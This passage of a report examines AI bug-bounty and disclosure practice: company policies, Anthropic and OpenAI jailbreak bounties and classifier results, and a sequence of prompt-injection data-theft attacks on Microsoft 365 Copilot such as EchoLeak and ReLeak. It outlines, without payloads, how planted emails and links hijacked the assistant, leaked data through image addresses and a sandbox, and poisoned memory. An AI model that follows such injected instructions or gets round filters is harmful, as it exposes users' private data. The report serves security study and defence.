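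Some of Anthropic's rules distinguish between an exploit and a vulnerability. If several reported flaws have the same underlying cause, Anthropic pays one bounty for all of them. It was also working on a broader fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks users of Claude Code, its coding assistant, to approve commands. It warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the planned fix covered them. These rules save Anthropic from paying repeatedly for one weakness and give researchers a reason to look for a different one. But researchers have to trust Anthropic's judgement about what the unfinished fix will cover.

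Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that only leads it to document a risk. The prize-winning report on OLMo led to a similar change in documentation, but $100 is unlikely to attract much research into misleading documentation.

### Policies at 264 AI companies

Piao and colleagues studied how common such rules are at 264 companies, which they took from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and other public sources for each company's disclosure policy, and found 168 policies or security contacts. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by theme and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

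One study found no reporting channel at 96 AI companies, or 36 per cent of those it examined. Another 40 per cent paid bounties, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8 per cent gave only a contact address or similar channel. Only 8 per cent of companies that build models lacked a channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine learning platforms.

The next table shows how companies treated some of the flaws that their policies mentioned.

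| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
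| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages leave out companies that did not mention the flaw. Only 14 of the 264 companies took a position on prompt injection, so the 71 per cent is ten companies. Others may accept reports of prompt injection under their general security rules.

Companies were most willing to accept reports of a flaw when their policies described it in terms of the damage to security. If a malicious email makes an assistant reveal a customer's file, a researcher could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data, and the second description will often have a better chance of being accepted. Piao and colleagues note that some people see no need for special AI rules because a leak of user data matters equally whether it results from SQL injection or prompt injection.

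Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrated impact as a reason for exclusions, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five mentioned problems reproducing it. Only two, including OpenAI, cited the difficulty of patching, though this difficulty may have led some companies to call a behaviour expected.

The researchers also sorted the companies by their overall approach:

- **Proactive companies (46, or 17 per cent)** explained how they handled AI flaws. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic actively encouraged reports, while OpenAI was among eight that sent AI issues to an unpaid channel. The study predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.
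- **Silent companies (115, or 44 per cent)** accepted security reports but did not mention AI flaws in their policies.
- **Restrictive companies (103, or 39 per cent)** included the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that explicitly rejected AI reports.

The last group is probably less deliberately "restrictive" than the label suggests, since many of these companies may be young and have no security process yet. Companies may also still fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. The coding company Cursor did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

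When a company builds on someone else's model, a researcher who finds a flaw may not know which model the company uses or who can fix it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they depend on.

### Bounties and the harms that reach the news

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, from the public AI Incident Database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports about such content. Model theft and adversarial examples, which received considerable attention in policies at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, accounted for less than 10 per cent of the incidents. Of the references to companies in misinformation cases, 26 per cent were to OpenAI, whose bounty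 rules excluded misinformation.

The database relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, so it probably overcounts misinformation and undercounts security flaws that companies quietly fixed. Its figures also don't measure how much harm each incident caused. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it appears from the percentages.

Even with perfect data, a bounty might not suit the most common harms. Chatbots are already known to invent facts, so paying for each new example would teach a company little. The DEF CON judges faced a similar problem with single jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies provide a way to report content problems, track trends and share data with outside researchers, though they do not argue that companies should pay for all such problems. If a company excludes these problems from its bounty and has no such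 system, nobody may be responsible for checking whether they are getting better.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

Language models have made plausible vulnerability reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check whether they are true. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid people for reporting flaws in curl, paused new submissions in 2026 because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings in AI-generated reports, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

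On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. It said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google plans to give an update in early 2027. Researchers can still report many AI flaws, because Google sends open-source flaws closely linked to its AI products to its AI programme (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). But Google also encouraged researchers to try its other programmes, which could move some of the excess submissions there.

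GitHub, the code-hosting service owned by Microsoft, kept its programme open but made it harder to submit weak reports. In May 2026 it began requiring a working demonstration of the harm, whether or not the researcher had used AI. Two months later, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier with higher payments, and new fixed payments for everyone else. These changes applied to reports submitted from 27 July.

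| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers can qualify for the higher tier with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Those without a sufficient record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme. This limit should reduce careless reports, since a newcomer can no longer submit dozens and hope that one succeeds. It may also deter people who are good at attacking models but have no background in security research, like the lawyer who performed best on Gray Swan's original platform.

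The biggest change for reports about AI products is that GitHub now generally treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the hostile content to an AI tool. GitHub complained that many reports described attacks in which a user chose to open malicious material. Under this rule, the recruiter in David C's example would be responsible for the hidden instruction in a candidate's CV. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, by contrast, pays for attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attacks are reliable and harmful enough.

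GitHub's position has a precedent in ordinary software, where running a stranger's program means accepting some risk. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that bypass a security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content. But its examples of misplaced trust include asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, which a cautious programmer might do because they have not yet decided whether to trust it. If companies treat the resulting attacks as users' mistakes, researchers have little reason to report them and the companies have less reason to limit what their tools can do.

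GitHub does not say how many weak reports it received or how many concerned AI products, so the effect of its rules on useful AI reports is unknown. A working demonstration is a reasonable requirement for most software bugs, but it is harder to provide when a model fails only occasionally. Anthropic also requires a working proof for every submission, and reserves the right to close theoretical or false reports written by AI. OpenAI goes further by paying extra for reports that help engineers isolate and repair a flaw. The larger prizes could attract better research, but they may also attract more automated submissions, which OpenAI's staff will have to sort through.

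## Bounties for universal jailbreaks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude most jailbreaks from their public bounties but run separate programmes that pay for universal ones. In each programme, outsiders try to defeat one named safeguard, so the company knows in advance what it would have to repair. Anthropic used the results to redesign its filters and published measurements from before and after the redesign. OpenAI's programme pages give the terms of each round but no results. Both companies forbid participants to publish what they find.

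### What Anthropic's filters are meant to stop

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that monitor conversations with Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic trains the filters on example conversations that a language model writes using the list. In the original design, one filter read the user's request, and another read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway.

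*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert, who can't tell good instructions from bad ones, would need reliable and detailed help with nearly all of them. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Real attackers could try again or look elsewhere for the missing answers, so this calculation probably overstates the protection.

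The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic paid for partial successes and reported them, but its headline claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### The private bounty and the public challenge

In 2024 Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten questions, but nine contained more than six. Anthropic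 paid $95,000 in total.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell. One report's apparent success against it came from a bug in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful content. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the automated grading rather than the filters.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did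 in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic deliberately left the filters unchanged during the challenge. In a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and updated the filters when someone got past them.

In May 2025, before Anthropic publicly deployed the next version, invited researchers tested it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. That round closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new round on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic now runs a permanent programme for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, each new universal jailbreak can earn up to $35,000, and participants get free access to the model they attack.

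### Two weaknesses and a new design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that the original design handled badly. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request among harmless-looking material. In the other, the model disguised its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that had no access to the question. Such attacks often made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32.3 per cent. The researchers worried about the gap between those two scores because it suggested that someone could find an attack that did less damage to the answers.

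Anthropic replaced the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This removed a blind spot that many attacks could use, instead of blocking one reported input. But the new filter needed 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair. Anthropic reduced the computation by adding a lighter first check, which passes only suspicious conversations to this filter. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check.

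In the table below, a serious flaw is a jailbreak that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
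| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the original design, after an average of 27 hours. They found one on the second version, after 100 hours, and none on the last two. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

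The fall in serious flaws is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the final version had been no stronger than the original, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious flaws on average, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions, replacing four of the questions and paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered fewer questions. Participants therefore had less reason to submit a jailbreak that worked on six questions, which would still have counted as a serious flaw.

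The saving in computing power is much clearer. Anthropic says the final version needs about 1 per cent extra computing power, compared with 23.7 per cent for the version it described in 2025. It also claims an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But by the time of the redesign, its own implementation of the original design was refusing only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

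### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's first biology bounty, for ChatGPT Agent, opened in July 2025, and a second, for GPT-5, followed within weeks. To win the $25,000 top prize, a participant had to find one prompt that, starting from a new chat, got the model to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set nearly the same terms, but the GPT-5 prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. Both products were already in use when OpenAI announced the bounties.

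OpenAI invited some researchers it already trusted and considered applications from others with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants for these two rounds submitted a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. All accepted participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

| Model | Testing or applications opened | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak |
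|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | July 2026 | Not announced | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited the GPT-5.5 round to the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI does not report on its programme page how many people took part in earlier rounds, whether anyone won, or what it changed as a result. It may have raised the prize because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only because it wanted more applicants.

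### What secrecy protects and what it hides

OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Participants in Anthropic's permanent programme may say that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", and may not reveal the questions or details of the filters.

Keeping the methods secret makes sense because someone who copied a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm, possibly with other companies' models too. The questions also need some protection, since a company could not reuse them if people had already practised on them.

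But these agreements restrict participants more than coordinated disclosure does. Under coordinated disclosure, Dropbox could tell the public that OpenAI's first filter for repeated tokens had failed. A participant who found that a fix for a biology jailbreak had failed would need the company's permission to say so. Anthropic's published failure rates are useful, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the questions and the grading system. Government institutes in the UK and US have tested versions of Anthropic's filters, which provides some independent scrutiny, though not by the public.

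Secrecy could also affect how urgently a company treats a flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four factors is how easily an attacker could obtain the method, and a method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on it. A zero makes sense as long as nobody else finds the method, but the company may not know if someone does.

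Bounty programmes could publish information about a flaw and its repair without revealing the attack. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this after testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published two weeks after the release, describes an early version that, with its external filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. After the update, the model refused every request in that test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout. Readers learn what kind of flaw SecureBio found, when it reported the flaw and whether the change worked on that test, but not how to get past the safeguards.

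### How to read a contest with no winner

A contest in which nobody wins shows only that the participants did not find a universal jailbreak in the time they had. If Anthropic's public challenge had ended after five days, its filters would have looked unbeaten. Even the lack of a winner among the 183 active participants in the private bounty is limited evidence of security. If one person in 339 can beat a system, as in the public challenge, a group of 183 has about a 58 per cent chance of containing nobody who can. The two systems were different, so this does not estimate the prototype's strength, but it shows that a single contest with no winner rules out little.

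The conditions also differ from those of a real attack. Participants in Anthropic's early rounds learned which of their answers had passed, whereas a non-expert trying to make a weapon would struggle to tell. This made the contest easier than the real task, so the participants' failure is meaningful evidence about non-experts with limited time. But participants could claim a reward once their answers were half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve them further. A well-funded group might keep working for much longer.

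Automated attackers make results from earlier human testing less reassuring. In one bounty for Anthropic's biology filters, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Anvil, an automated tester built on Claude. It found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biology test combinations and matched them in the other, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). The bounty mostly measured what people could do without such a tool. Anthropic can use Anvil to find flaws before attackers do, but attackers may build similar tools.

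A contest for universal jailbreaks also provides little evidence about narrower ones. SC Media reports that before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a bounty involving about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work had produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

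Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

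Companies and researchers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Hall (2026) writes in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, which runs a rival bounty, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN has a commercial interest in finding jailbreaks, but its figures also show progress, from 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. In another case, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's public examples and said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Without an agreed standard, a company's report of no universal jailbreak and a critic's report of several successful jailbreaks can both be true.

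A bounty tests a filter only where the company has turned it on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Bounty participants could not have discovered this because they were attacking a version with the filters on.

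## Repeated data leaks through prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that businesses use to search and summarise their emails, files, meetings and chats. A stranger who controls it through prompt injection may be able to steal anything it retrieves for the employee using it. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published several attacks that did this. Microsoft blocked each reported attack, but strangers could still make Copilot follow instructions in their emails.

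### EchoLeak

Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI products, reported the flaw it called EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The attack was "zero-click", meaning the attacker only had to send an email, and the employee did not have to open it or follow a link.

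Copilot answers a question by retrieving related material from the employee's mailbox, files and chats, and passing it to a language model along with the question. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the attacker's email could be among that material if it seemed relevant. The model then received the attacker's instructions and the company's confidential information in the same text. It followed the instructions and put some of that information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, the information went to the attacker.

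Microsoft had several barriers against this, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier was supposed to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, but the email read like ordinary instructions to a colleague. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from elsewhere. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the researchers made it leave out the email.

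Programmers can fix most of these failures with ordinary changes, such as making Copilot recognise more kinds of link or stopping the Teams service from contacting unknown servers. The classifier is harder to fix because office email is full of legitimate instructions, and Ravia considers this sort of attack inherently difficult to detect.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, according to the news site Information Security Buzz, and the details came out on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, received a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers. But he also writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, so organisations using Copilot had very likely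 been at risk.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In his view, a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot needs the first two because customers want it to read both company files and incoming mail, so the easiest place to intervene is in how it can send data out.

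### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis published another attack on the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the attack could steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. This time the victim had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address. The technology site The Next Web points out that anti-phishing tools were therefore unlikely to flag it.

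SearchLeak's attack instructions were in the link itself, so Copilot did not have to retrieve a malicious email. The attack combined three weaknesses. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists prompt injection through Copilot's search function and a race condition while the browser was displaying Copilot's answer. A race condition is a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. The data then left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

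Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and fixed it on its servers early that month. It rated the flaw critical on its own scale but gave it a medium CVSS score of 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 after judging that the attack needed no user interaction, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. Scorers had also disagreed about whether the password bug in curl required user interaction.

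### Two attacks on a different Copilot

Microsoft also runs Copilot Personal, a separate assistant for consumers that news reports have sometimes confused with Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the attack of that name affected only Copilot Personal.

It is less clear which product was affected by a password leak reported in August 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that week in which a secret input made the assistant give away a password. The date and details match CoSnitch, an attack that Varonis published on 18 August. InternetUA's *Copilot випадково відкрив хакерам секретну команду* (2026) also places CoSnitch in Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) identifies the product as Copilot Personal, and Varonis is the better authority because it found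 the attack. Neither attack therefore shows that a fix to Microsoft 365 Copilot failed, though together they show how Microsoft handled two similar flaws in one product.

In Reprompt, clicking a link opened Copilot and immediately ran a request written by the attacker. A safeguard removed private information from a web address before Copilot visited it, but only on the first visit. In a test, it removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and let the same phrase through on the second. Varonis suspected that Microsoft had limited the check to keep Copilot fast. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026).

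CoSnitch also began with a link. Normally, a link could fill in a request to Copilot, but the user had to press Enter to run it. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a request could not run by itself, and from its explanations they learned of an undocumented setting that made requests run automatically. An attacker could then use a link to make Copilot search the victim's connected accounts and send out the results by visiting a web address. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password from a connected Gmail account.

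The researchers also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions stayed until the user deleted them, even if the user changed passwords. Blocking new entries would not by itself remove instructions already planted, and Varonis does not report whether Microsoft looked for them.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The IT company Fame Systems mentions a quiet partial fix in February, but Varonis does not. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301.

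### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose team discovered EchoLeak, in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team announced three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026).

All three attacks began much as EchoLeak had, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary question. They differed in how the data left, according to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026). One attack put the data in the address of an image, which Bing then fetched. Another had Copilot save a document containing a link, and the data left when Microsoft's systems later processed the file. The last used Copilot's ability to run code. Microsoft's documentation said that this code ran in an isolated environment (a sandbox) with no outgoing connections, but the researchers managed to open one,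 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

Cato reported the attacks between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the route through the sandbox on 17 September, the one through saved files on 11 November and the one through Bing on 15 November. Cato knew of no cases in which attackers had used these routes, but it concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial reason to be pessimistic because it sells protection against such attacks, but its three working attacks are good evidence for its view.

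Between those reports, the security blog Embrace The Red told Microsoft in 2025 about several flaws in the business and consumer versions of Copilot. The blog's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers data theft through a preview of HTML, the code behind web pages, and attacks that persist in Copilot's memory. Microsoft patched these under a single number, CVE-2026-24299.

### What each fix closed

The finders describe the attacks in much more detail than they describe Microsoft's fixes. The table therefore lists the components each attack used, any of which Microsoft might have changed, and the last column is partly inference.

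| Flaw | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Published | CVE | Components involved | What the fix closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | Injection classifier, link removal, image rules, Teams service | Probably the way out |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | By June 2026 | Early June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | CVE-2026-42824 | Search links, display of answers, Bing | Unclear |
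| ReLeak: code | Cato | July–August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-78501 | Code sandbox | Probably the way out |
| ReLeak: files | Cato | July–August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-124132 | Saved documents and their processing | Probably the way out |
| ReLeak: images | Cato | July–August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | CVE-2026-124115 | Image loading, Bing | Probably the way out |
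| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Varonis | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | None given by Varonis | Links that run requests, check on web visits | Unclear |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Varonis | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 | Undocumented link setting, web visits, memory | Unclear |

The ReLeak dates are the best evidence that Microsoft was blocking individual routes for leaking data rather than stopping Copilot from following instructions in emails. All three attacks depended on Copilot following such instructions. If the September fix had prevented that, it would also have disabled the other two attacks, and Microsoft would not have needed separate fixes in November.

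The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak. Microsoft may have improved its classifier in 2025, but its protections against prompt injection did not stop any of the three ReLeak attacks in 2026. Whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak did not reliably keep a stranger's instructions from reaching the model.

### Failed fixes or separate faults

A fix most clearly fails when a small variation on the reported attack gets past it, as happened with OpenAI's first filter for repeated tokens. By that test, most of the later flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot look like separate faults of the same class rather than failed fixes. Repairing a Teams service or link removal did not affect whether code could escape from a sandbox. Faisal observes that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, became another way for data to leak.

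The route through Bing is the hardest to classify. EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks both hid data in the address of an image and relied on a trusted Microsoft service to pass it on. The list of approved image addresses that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every service on that list for the same weakness. It may have done so and missed something, or Bing may have changed afterwards. In any case, an attack closely resembling EchoLeak worked until November 2026, about 18 months after the original fix.

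SearchLeak had also sent data out through Bing, and Microsoft fixed it less than two months before Cato began reporting the ReLeak attacks. If SearchLeak and ReLeak used the same fault in Bing, the June fix was incomplete, but the published accounts do not establish that they did.

Both Varonis attacks on Copilot Personal depended on a link that made Copilot run a request. CoSnitch used a leftover setting to restore this behaviour after Microsoft had apparently restricted it. It is uncertain whether this means the repair of Reprompt failed, because Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the confirmed Reprompt patch in January. However, Microsoft knew about both problems by January, and that month's patch left CoSnitch working for another seven months.

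The answer also depends on what counts as the vulnerability. If each route for leaking data is a separate vulnerability, Microsoft has fixed a series of them, some within weeks. But if the vulnerability is that Copilot follows instructions in text from outsiders, EchoLeak and ReLeak were different exploits of the same one, which Microsoft has not fixed. Cato takes the second view, which better explains why the reports keep coming. The first is more useful to an engineer, who can close a route but has no known way to make a language model immune to injection.

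### Microsoft's layers of defence

Microsoft surrounds the model with several defences, so an attacker has to get past each one. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes its attack as a chain of bypasses, and SearchLeak needed three weaknesses in sequence. Relying on several weaknesses makes an attack harder to build but easier to stop, because fixing any one of them blocks it.

The drawback is that the repair can leave the other weaknesses in place. Someone who finds a new way to send data out can combine it with an old way of getting instructions past the classifier. The number of routes out also grows with the product, and Microsoft has to secure all of them because an attacker needs only one.

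A broader repair would limit what a stranger's text can influence. Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation". An email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use the company's internal information. He compares this with stack overflows, a type of memory bug in ordinary programs. Naming that type of bug helped security engineers build a specific defence against it, and he hopes the same will happen here. His idea resembles the rule of thumb about privileges that David C relays.

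Either rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but applying it strictly would also stop useful work. An employee might ask Copilot whether a supplier's quote fits the department's budget, and Copilot can't answer without combining an outside email with an inside file. Microsoft could allow the comparison and block any outgoing connection while the outside email is in use, but then Copilot could not look up the supplier's website in the same conversation.

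Reprompt suggests a more modest improvement. Copilot's safeguard worked on the first web visit and failed only because Microsoft had not applied it to later visits. Varonis recommends that such checks also cover repeated actions and follow-up requests.

### Which injections Microsoft treats as vulnerabilities

Microsoft's handling of these cases indicates how it applies its severity ratings for AI flaws. It assigned a CVE number to every attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described here. Each attack led to data theft, and Microsoft defined the EchoLeak flaw by that result in its advisory. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the advisory as describing an injection that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network".

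These cases do not show how Microsoft would treat an injection with a milder effect, such as a hidden line in a CV that makes Copilot write a flattering summary. The model would make the same mistake, but no data would leave the company.

Microsoft's approach is compatible with NVIDIA's argument that CVE numbers belong to applications rather than models. EchoLeak's CVE number is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, although the language model that followed the injected instructions was OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft connected the model to people's mailboxes and is best able to block the routes through which data can leak. OpenAI, by contrast, generally does not issue CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers.

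### Repairs that customers cannot see

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ReLeak flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Fixes made this way protect a small firm with no security staff as quickly as a large bank.

But customers also have no version number to check, so a CVE number for Copilot is mainly a record that the flaw existed, and even that record can arrive late. According to Faisal, two of the three ReLeak numbers were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, meaning their full catalogue entries had not yet appeared.

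Customers also depend heavily on Microsoft to tell them whether anyone has used a flaw against them. CoSnitch sent the stolen data out in a request that looked like Copilot's ordinary visits to web pages, and Varonis warns that most companies' monitoring tools would miss it. Microsoft is much better placed to search for past attacks, but customers have little means of checking its statement that EchoLeak affected none of them.

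## Coding assistants with unannounced fixes and published unfixed flaws

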